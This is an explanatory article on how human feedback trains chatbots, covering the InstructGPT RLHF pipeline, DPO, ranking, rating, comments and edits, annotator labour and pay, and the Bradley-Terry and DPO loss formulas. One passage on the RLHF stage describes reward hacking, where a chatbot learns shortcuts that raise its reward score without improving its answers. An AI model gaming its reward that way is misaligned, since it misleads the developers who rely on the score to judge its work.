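# Ranking, suggesting and correcting chatbot responses: the forms of human feedback, what each tells a model, and how reliable annotators are

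## How people's judgements are used to train a chatbot

In chatbot development, human feedback means the judgements, answers and edits that people produce to train a language model. These people, who are usually paid, are annotators, also called labelers, contractors or AI trainers. They rank a model's responses by quality, score them, comment on their faults, edit them and write better ones. OpenAI used such feedback to train InstructGPT, which it described in a 2022 paper, and ChatGPT, which it released later that year. AI systems have since taken over part of the judging.

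### Why predicting text is not enough

A prompt is the text that someone gives a chatbot, and a response is the text that the chatbot returns. The chatbot's language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this process, called sampling, until the response is complete. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce many different responses, some much more likely than others. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) therefore describes a model by the probability π(y|x) of each response y to a prompt x. Training on human feedback changes those probabilities.

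Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres. The same model might produce Response A, "About 90 °C, because the air pressure is lower at that height," and Response B, "At 3,000 metres water always boils at 100 °C." Response A is right. In a worked physics problem, Dychko calculates about 90 °C from the air pressure at that altitude, and Colorado State University Extension's *High Elevation Food Preparation Guide* gives 193 °F (roughly 89 °C) at 10,000 feet, which is 3,048 metres. Response B is wrong, though confidently worded, because 100 °C is the boiling point at sea level.

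Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities, but it trains the model to produce likely text, which may not be true or useful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. The model should have learned that the misconception is common, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

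A model trained only to predict text can also miss the task altogether. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the untruthful and toxic outputs of GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, partly to its being trained to predict the next word rather than to do what the user wants. In one example OpenAI published, the prompt asks for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests, such as to explain gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old, which would be a reasonable way to continue a page of exercises but is useless as an answer.

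### The InstructGPT pipeline

The standard account of the remedy is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. Researchers, including several members of the same team, had already used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the wide mix of requests that customers sent to OpenAI, from brainstorming to rewriting.

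The team first collected demonstrations, in which an annotator read a prompt and wrote the response the model should give. They gathered these for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the text to predict is now a good answer to a request. For the first models, the annotators also had to write the prompts, because customers did not often send plain instructions to GPT-3.

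Fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches a model to imitate them, but demonstrations don't show how good the model's own responses are. To provide that information, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The team then removed the final layer of a fine-tuned model and trained the model to output a single score for a prompt and response together. Training this reward model pushes its score for the preferred response in each pair above its score for the other, and the gap between the two scores represents the odds that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring response.

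A second model, called the reward model, stands in for the annotators during the last stage of training because that stage needs scores for more new responses than people can read. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes it as a way to keep the reward tied to human preferences while asking people less often. The reward model predicts those preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into groups, reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data was used in training 72.4% of the time, and the choices of a group left out of training 69.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and no reward model could reach 100% because annotators do not always agree. The small drop between the two figures suggests that the models had learned something broader than the preferences of particular annotators.

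The last stage is reinforcement learning, which here means adjusting the chatbot so that its responses earn higher scores. The chatbot responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model has learned to score response A above response B, answers like A become more likely, and with luck the same holds for questions about altitude that no annotator saw. This stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The whole procedure, from human judgements through a reward model to a retrained chatbot, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can repeat it by having annotators rank the improved chatbot's responses, although most of the comparisons in this project came from models at the fine-tuning stage.

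A chatbot trained to maximize a stand-in for human judgement can learn shortcuts that raise its score without making its responses any better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial, calls this reward hacking. To guard against it, Ouyang and colleagues applied a penalty at every token that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model. RLHF also made their model worse at some standard academic tests, such as translation from French and questions about a passage of text. They removed much of this loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

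The annotators preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Both models have 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but the annotators also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Training on demonstrations alone produced a clear gain over a well-prompted GPT-3, and training on comparisons added another. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

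The preference figures are limited evidence of improvement, because the main test asked people whether they preferred the new responses, which is what the training had aimed for. Annotators who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which supports the result, but they came from the same two suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to human values more broadly. The drop in invented information is better evidence that the model had improved in a way that does not depend on taste.

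OpenAI estimates that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, so the company describes feedback as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. On that view, when an annotator prefers response A, the feedback mostly makes the model more likely to use the fact about altitude, which was probably somewhere in the pretraining text, rather than teaching it physics.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained in nearly the same way. In the post that introduced it, OpenAI (2022) reports that trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI then took a message from a conversation between a trainer and the chatbot, sampled several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. OpenAI also acknowledges that during reinforcement learning there is "currently no source of truth". A reward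 model trained on rankings learns only from the annotators' choices. If most annotators believed that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, the reward model would learn to score response B above response A, and the chatbot would learn to give answers like B.

### DPO, the shorter route

RLHF requires developers to train a separate reward model and then run a reinforcement learning procedure that is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* introduced a method, usually called DPO, that avoids both steps. DPO trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Training makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

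Developers keep a frozen copy of the chatbot as it was before this training and measure the changes against it. The more likely the chatbot has become to produce a response, relative to the copy, the higher that response's score. The chatbot's own probabilities therefore replace the separate reward model, and the comparison with the copy discourages the chatbot from changing too much, much like the penalty in RLHF. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens the process to supervised learning and points out that a poorly trained reward model, which DPO does not need, can do great damage to every later stage.

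DPO still requires annotators because it uses the same comparisons as RLHF, including any mistakes in them. One disadvantage is that DPO in its basic form learns only from the pairs already in the dataset, while a reward model can score new responses that no person has looked at.

### What an annotator can do with a response

Ranking became the usual form of feedback, but an annotator shown the boiling-water question and its two responses could give feedback in several other ways. Each produces a different kind of training data.

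| Form of feedback | What the annotator does | What is left for training |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Places A above B | An order |
| Rating | Gives A a 6 and B a 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 | A number for each response |
| Suggestion: a demonstration | Writes an answer from scratch: "Roughly 90 °C. Thinner air presses less on the water, so it boils at a lower temperature." | A target text |
| Suggestion: a comment | Writes about B: "100 °C is only right near sea level. The boiling point falls as you climb." | A remark |
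| Correction | Changes "100" to "about 90" in B | A before-and-after pair |

Ranking means putting two or more responses to the same prompt in order of quality. Ranking only two is called a pairwise comparison, and the result is recorded as a preference pair, which can be used to train a reward model or to train the chatbot directly with direct preference optimization (DPO). The pair shows that the annotator preferred response A to response B, but not why. If the prompt asked for a temperature, the pair includes the correct one only if A happens to state it.

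A rating is a score for a single response on a fixed scale. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they asked annotators to rate the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7 and to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contained made-up information. Unlike a ranking, ratings can show that two responses are both bad.

A suggestion is new content from the annotator. It may be a whole answer, which the InstructGPT pipeline calls a demonstration and uses directly for supervised fine-tuning. Or it may be a comment on how to improve an existing response. A comment can state a lesson more explicitly than other forms of feedback, for example that the boiling point depends on altitude, but it does not answer the user's question, so it has to be turned into an answer before it can serve as a training target. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language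 model receives the original text and the comment and writes several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions.

In a correction, or edit, the annotator changes only the faulty part of the model's response. Response B becomes "At 3,000 metres water always boils at about 90 °C", which is true but less helpful than A because it still gives no reason. The corrected version can serve as a target text. The original and corrected versions also form a preference pair that differs only where the mistake was.

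### Human feedback beside AI judges and automatic checks

By 2026, people supply only part of the feedback used to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes two substitutes. In AI feedback, a model replaces the annotator and picks the better of two responses. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result against a known answer or runs a test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, and associates human preferences with making assistants helpful and safe. Where no single answer is correct, developers can write out criteria and have an AI judge score each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. The statistical review similarly warns that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge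 distorts what the chatbot learns.

Laboratories disclose little about how much of the feedback comes from people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could cover the choices of AI judges as well as people's. Anthropic's system card for the model has a section on crowd workers. People are most clearly needed for work that no program can check. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gives diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples, and describes how to scale up expert supervision there as an open question. Even the boiling-water question is partly of this kind, since a program can look for "90" in a response but can't as easily judge whether the explanation would satisfy the person who asked.

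## Who does the annotation work and what they are asked to do

Most annotators work through labour brokers and data firms rather than directly for the company whose chatbot they are training. They often work under confidentiality clauses, and some never learn which model their work is for. Outsiders learn about the job mainly from leaks and interviews, and occasionally from a company that publishes a dataset along with the procedure used to create it.

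### Reviewing ChatGPT conversations: Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read people's conversations with ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million users, and judge the chatbot's responses (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). OpenAI's internal name for the programme is Project Lily, and 404 Media had seen its instruction guides, chat channels, rating system and some of the real prompts.

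An annotator on the project opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees a real user's prompt, which can include the whole conversation around it but not the username. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt. It describes what the user has used the chatbot for before and, in some cases, mentions where they live. The annotator writes a short account of what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT responses to the prompt. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the 404 Media investigation.

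Suppose an annotator sees the question about boiling water at 3,000 metres below a summary that mentions a trekking holiday. The annotator might write that the user wants to cook at a mountain camp, and should then rate a response that gives only the temperature lower than one that also advises a longer cooking time. Writing down the user's aim first presumably keeps annotators focused on the request, but two people who understand it differently will still rate the same response differently.

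According to one of the guides, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user intends, gives accurate help, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. Many of the more detailed criteria concern style. Annotators mark responses down for sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily), emojis, a patronising tone and stock "AI-speak" phrasing. They also penalise ChatGPT for presenting itself as a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the chatbot may say that it found some information but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to".

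Although the guide mentions accuracy, annotators on Project Lily do not check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks facts separately, which is plausible but unconfirmed. An annotator would notice a mistake such as the claim that water boils at 100 °C on a mountain only if they already knew it was false. A score of seven from this project is therefore good evidence that a response reads well but weak evidence that it is correct.

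One contractor told 404 Media that the work pays more than $50 an hour and is "very rote", and that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another. Crossing Hurdles, a recruitment firm, finds some of the annotators, and Mercor, a company that supplies workers to AI developers, handles their pay. Project Lily is only part of OpenAI's human review. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), the company's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors have lost their jobs for using a chatbot to do the work.

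OpenAI's reply was mostly about privacy. The company said it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information such as names and addresses. It acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifiers, especially in short conversations. Under the guide, annotators must escalate any task in which they find personal information. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its site where it says that humans may review content to "improve model performance". According to International Business Times Australia, the setting that permits this is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business and education accounts, and switching it off does not protect earlier conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media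 that it also uses human review, but only for users who have opted in.

The problem is older than Project Lily. Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to Smith (2025) in Fortune. They said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies.

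### HelpSteer3: one group comments, another edits

The chip maker Nvidia has published its procedure in much more detail than any leak provides. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), some annotators wrote comments on chatbot responses, and others used those comments to correct the responses. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part. The data firm Scale AI recruited those who worked in English, and the translation company Translated recruited the rest.

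The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and Nvidia told annotators to skip any that contained personal information. Various models generated two responses to each prompt. Members of the first group then wrote a comment of two to ten sentences on each response. Every comment had to open by rating the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and also included an explanation. Annotators assessed the two responses one at a time but could look at both before finalising their comments, which discouraged them from being too harsh about minor faults.

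Between three and five people commented on each response, and Nvidia kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most. In early checks, the annotator who disagreed with the rest had usually made a mistake, such as rating a response slightly helpful when four others found it perfect. The rule is sensible on average, but it also discards the comment of an annotator who is the only one to notice an error. For example, if four people accepted a response saying that water boils at 100 °C at 3,000 metres and the fifth marked it down, the rule would discard the fifth person's comment.

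The second group edited each response to address its comments and wrote a summary of the changes. Nvidia sent them only responses of middling quality, because perfect responses need no edits and unhelpful ones need a complete rewrite. After filtering, the dataset had comments on 81,642 responses and edited versions of 14,461. Nvidia used the comments and edits to train one model to write comments and another to make edits.

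At first, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing, and Nvidia had to send tasks back for a second attempt. These bad edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same kinds of response lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suggest the reason is that deleting text takes less effort than writing it.

Separating the jobs makes such failures easier to catch, since a reviewer can compare each edit with the comments it was supposed to follow. It also makes the editor depend on the first group's comments. An editor who reads the comment "100 °C is only right near sea level" knows what is wrong with the response but still has to find the right temperature. Nvidia let annotators in the first group use the internet to check facts but banned them from using language models.

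### Time, skill and cost

Rating is among the simplest of these jobs to organise. For *HelpSteer*, an earlier Nvidia project, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators in the United States score responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. Each prompt had four responses, so it needed 20 scores. They argue that rating scales better than comparison, because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. This is a fair point if annotators judge every pair separately, but a weaker one for rankings like those behind InstructGPT, where a single ordering supplied every pair.

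The annotators still had to pass preliminary assignments, including checks of their English, and then take a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. At least two other people then reviewed every annotation, so each rating took the time of at least three people.

Annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 average 438 characters, but the length varies by subject. Comments on code average 519 characters, because annotators often had to check how a program worked and could then point to specific faults, while comments on responses in other languages average 339. Edits to code responses added 782 characters on average, probably because editors inserted explanations and covered cases that the original program did not. Edits in the other categories changed the average length by no more than 100 characters. For the science and coding tasks, Scale AI accepted only people with relevant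 qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer.

Some tasks require the annotator to write everything from scratch, including a prompt, an ideal answer and the criteria for judging other answers, which can take several hours. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135 in wages, before review and the broker's share. A developer can therefore afford far fewer of these tasks than rating tasks.

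### From crowd workers to hired specialists

Some of the early work behind ChatGPT required little more than the ability to read and was paid accordingly. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* summarises a Time investigation into Sama, an outsourcing firm whose employees labelled disturbing passages of text for the chatbot's content filter. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama said it expected about 70 a shift. The case shows what companies paid for the simplest labelling, but it does not give a going rate for chatbot feedback, because these workers were not ranking responses.

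Judging responses called for people who wrote well. Firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of workers to write what a helpful assistant would say and to score a chatbot's responses. Scale AI launched a platform for this work, Outlier, in 2023. Nieman Lab found journalists on it, some with more than a decade of experience. Outlier paid them by the hour for tasks such as drafting test prompts and grading responses for factual accuracy and grammar. Surge runs a similar platform, DataAnnotation.

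Companies then began to recruit annotators by profession. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment site that matched engineers abroad with technology companies, and switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data after AI developers kept asking for them. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, which lists astronomers, comedians and investment bankers among the experts it looks for. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150. The Turkish news site bianet put Mercor's annualised gross revenue at about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier.

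OpenAI also buys specialist work through other brokers. For a project called Stagecraft, Handshake AI pays 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour to write realistic simulations of jobs from soil science to commercial flying. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) reports that Handshake reviews each submission twice before OpenAI reviews it a third time.

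Specialists are offered such rates because a layperson can't check a specialist's answer. Judging a proposed treatment for a rash takes a dermatologist, for example, and a layperson choosing between two proposals will probably go by how well they are written. The published rates are often the maximum for a profession, though, and a broker can hire a specialist and then assign work that has little to do with the speciality.

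### Writing rubrics

The specialists now spend much of their time writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains the demand. Chatbots trained on people's scores had become good at sounding intelligent but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception because a computer can test code automatically, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. To create one, AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals define in detail what good work in their field looks like.

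The article follows a former content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to AI and then found a job through Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and never explained what the project was for.

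A rubric for the boiling-water question might award one point for a temperature between 89 and 91 °C and another for mentioning the lower air pressure. Response A would earn both points and response B neither. A third response, "Around 90 °C, so cook your pasta for longer", would earn one, even if it was written after the rubric. An AI judge can use the rubric to score any new response produced during training, while a ranking covers only the responses the annotator read.

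That means each human decision, including each mistake, affects more responses. Misranking two responses spoils one comparison, but an annotator who writes 100 °C into a rubric makes every correct answer to that question lose a point. The advice about pasta earns nothing because the rubric's author didn't think of it, although a hungry hiker might value it more than the physics. A person comparing the responses directly could have given it credit.

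### Working conditions that affect the feedback

The largest set of figures on conditions in the United States comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study published by the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The CWA's Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy organisation, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The sample is small, and the publisher campaigns on behalf of such workers. The study also covers more than chatbot feedback, since it quotes at least one worker who rates search results for Google. Its percentages are better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are across the industry.

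Of the workers' complaints, time limits affect quality most directly. Some employers set an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers with such a target said it was often too short for accurate work. An annotator on a tight limit may not have the minute or two needed to look up a boiling point, and the easiest course is then to trust whichever response sounds more certain. bianet describes a stricter case, involving a communications specialist going by the name Victoria who worked for a leading AI laboratory through a broker. She said that the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and that she received no pay for tasks that ran over, which gives annotators a financial reason to stop checking.

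Work outside people's competence also appears to be common. In the union's survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. Katya, whose first project at Mercor had lasted only two days, was offered a second on a Sunday evening. The introductory video call took place 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked that night until she had to sleep. Her task was to assess a chatbot's conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She had to judge whether the chatbot's tone suited them, which is hard without knowing the learners' language or classrooms.

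Instructions can also change during a project. Victoria said that the rubrics on hers shifted constantly and that team leaders rarely answered questions about them, with some putting "No DMs!" on their profiles. Together with the contradictory guidelines on Project Lily, this suggests that even careful annotators can give conflicting ratings, for example if they read the guide in different weeks.

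Unpaid time lowers annotators' effective hourly wage and discourages them from preparing properly. The workers in the union's survey reported a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter also spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for this time. Eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones would reduce $15 an hour to less than $12. When training is unpaid, an annotator who studies the guidelines carefully earns less per hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Britain who did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months, which took his earnings below the minimum wage. Some of that training was for projects that never started.

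Annotation work can be insecure even at higher rates. In *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, Vermes describes an Ivy League PhD graduate who took a job at $55 an hour through Mercor and learned two weeks into her first project that the contract was ending. If projects regularly end this quickly, annotators have little time to get used to one set of criteria before moving to another.

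These accounts explain how poor conditions could lead to poor feedback, but none measures the effect. None compares ratings given under a tight time limit with ratings of the same responses given without time pressure. The closest to direct evidence is Nvidia's finding that its editors took the easier route of deleting text, and those editors worked on a project with published rules and several layers of checking.

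Scale AI told Nvidia that it bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, shows the rate openly, and runs a support team and an anonymous hotline for complaints. Translated said that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and that it takes measures against overwork. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that many of its experts consider it their responsibility to pass their knowledge on to the models. However, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle legal claims that included unpaid waiting time and the misclassification of workers as contractors, and bianet reports that Surge AI faces similar claims over wages and employment status.

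## Ranking and scoring responses

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. When an annotator ranks response A above response B, developers need a formula that turns this ranking into a loss, which is high when the model's scores contradict the ranking and low when they match it. The usual formula comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that is much older than chatbots.

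### From one comparison to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response to a prompt has a hidden score, its reward r. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when A and B have equal rewards, and it approaches 1 as A's reward increasingly exceeds B's.

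Suppose that a reward model gives 1.2 to response A, which puts the boiling point at 3,000 metres at about 90 °C, and 0.4 to response B, which puts it at 100 °C. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator would choose A 69% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

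If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, so a label in favour of A pushes A's reward up and B's down. Once the gap between the two rewards has grown from 0.8 to 2, the loss on that label is 0.13.

If 69 of 100 annotators choose A and 31 choose B, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by about 0.80. The reward gap is therefore an estimate of how often people would choose one response over the other. If all 100 choose A, there is no best gap, because a larger one always lowers the loss further.

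The model also assumes that a single set of rewards can describe everyone's choices, but a group can break that assumption even when each person is consistent. For example, suppose one annotator cares most about accuracy and ranks three responses A, B, C, another wants brevity and ranks them B, C, A, and a third goes by tone and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three responses the same reward, as if nobody had a preference. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found cycles that no single set of rewards could explain when language models chose repeatedly between pairs of items, such as jokes. They tested for cycles in the models' own choices, not in annotators' judgements of chatbot responses, so their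 results don't show how often real preference data has this problem.

### Rankings of several responses

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is exp(r) for that response divided by the sum of exp(r) for all the responses still available. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

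A third response, C, "That depends on how hot your stove is," has a reward of −0.3. The values of exp(r) for A, B and C are 3.32, 1.49 and 0.74, which add up to 5.55. The chance of picking A first is 3.32 / 5.55, or 0.60, and the chance of then picking B over C is 1.49 / 2.23, or 0.67. Multiplying the two gives the order A, B, C a probability of about 0.40, compared with about 0.04 for the reverse order. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's order.

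The InstructGPT team instead broke each ranking into pairs and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the team got 6 to 36 pairs from each ranking of 4 to 9 responses.

These pairs are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, A must be above C, so the third pair adds no new judgement. Treating the three pairs as separate events would give a probability of about 0.17 to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking can't produce. Mistakes are linked too. If an annotator puts response B at the top of a list of nine because they wrongly believe that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, that one error affects all eight pairs that contain B. So 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 separate comparisons.

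When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. In a ranking of K responses, each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so one pass could use a response from a nine-way ranking for eight separate updates.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from one ranking together. The reward model scores each response once, and the program computes the loss for every pair from those scores, then updates the model once using the average. This stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on new comparisons. The method also takes less computation, since nine responses need only nine passes through the reward model, and the averaging stops a nine-way ranking from counting six times as much as a four-way one. It does not correct a misplaced response,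 which still distorts every pair it belongs to.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization uses the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. A constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Here π(y|x) is again the chatbot's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the frozen copy's. For any given reward, mathematicians had already worked out which chatbot achieves the goal best:

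π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The copy's probabilities grow or shrink according to the reward, and Z(x) rescales them so that they add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* turns this equation around to express the reward in terms of the chatbot:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every response the chatbot could possibly give, which makes it far too expensive to calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for A and B, and it disappears when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

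loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

This is the reward-model loss with each reward replaced by β times the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot has become to give that response.

At the start of training, the chatbot and the copy are identical, so the gap between A and B is zero. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.8 requires the odds of A against B to rise about 3,000-fold, for example by making A 55 times more likely and B 55 times less likely. The change per token is much smaller, since a response of 20 tokens becomes 55 times more likely if each token becomes about 22% more likely.

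Each update is larger when the chatbot's current order is more wrong, so a pair that it already orders correctly by a wide margin changes it very little. In the team's tests, a simpler version without this weighting could make the chatbot's output degenerate.

DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO in the team's experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later results on a larger model were less favourable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports training a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with three versions of DPO. All three scored about 53 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares responses with those of an older model. The chatbot had scored 55.7 before this training. PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 85.0. The comparison somewhat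 favours reinforcement learning, because its reward model had learned from ratings as well as preferences, but it still gives developers a reason to keep the reward model if they have the resources.

### Ties and graded preferences

The Bradley-Terry loss requires one response in each pair to be marked as preferred, so it cannot use ties. Developers can either allow ties and discard those pairs, which wastes annotators' work, or forbid ties, which makes some choices nearly arbitrary.

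Nvidia did not let annotators choose a tie in the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, because the team wanted them to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. If two responses were otherwise equal, the guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter one. A reward model trained on such a pair learns that shorter is better, just as it would if the extra length had really annoyed the annotator. Averaging still produced ties. The team kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair, as it later did with the comments in HelpSteer3. In 22% of the pairs, the average of those judgements rounded to zero, usually because annotators had slight preferences in opposite directions, and the team left those pairs out of training.

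Annotators also had to say how strong their preference was. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste between responses that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Better" was for a clear winner over a response that was still appropriate, and "much better" was for a significant difference, such as one correct response and one incorrect one. Under these rules, response A is much better than response B, because B has the wrong temperature. If B had given the right temperature in a clumsier sentence, A would have been only slightly better, a distinction that an ordinary preference pair doesn't record.

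To use this extra information, the loss must include the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The table shows two ways to include it, where d is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The last two columns give the loss for the example gap of 0.8.

| Loss | Formula | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
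| Regular | −log σ(d) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 0.80 | 2.31 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | 0.37 | 1.11 |

Meta's Llama 2 team introduced the margin loss, which stays high until the gap between the two responses' scores is well above the margin m. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the dataset. They argue that the margin loss penalizes a reward model too heavily when it orders a pair correctly but with too small a gap. They also expect annotators' mistakes to affect the scaled loss less, because people are more likely to misorder close pairs, which it gives less weight.

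RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses in 2,985 cases. Models trained with the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. Strength labels therefore helped a little, but only with the scaled loss.

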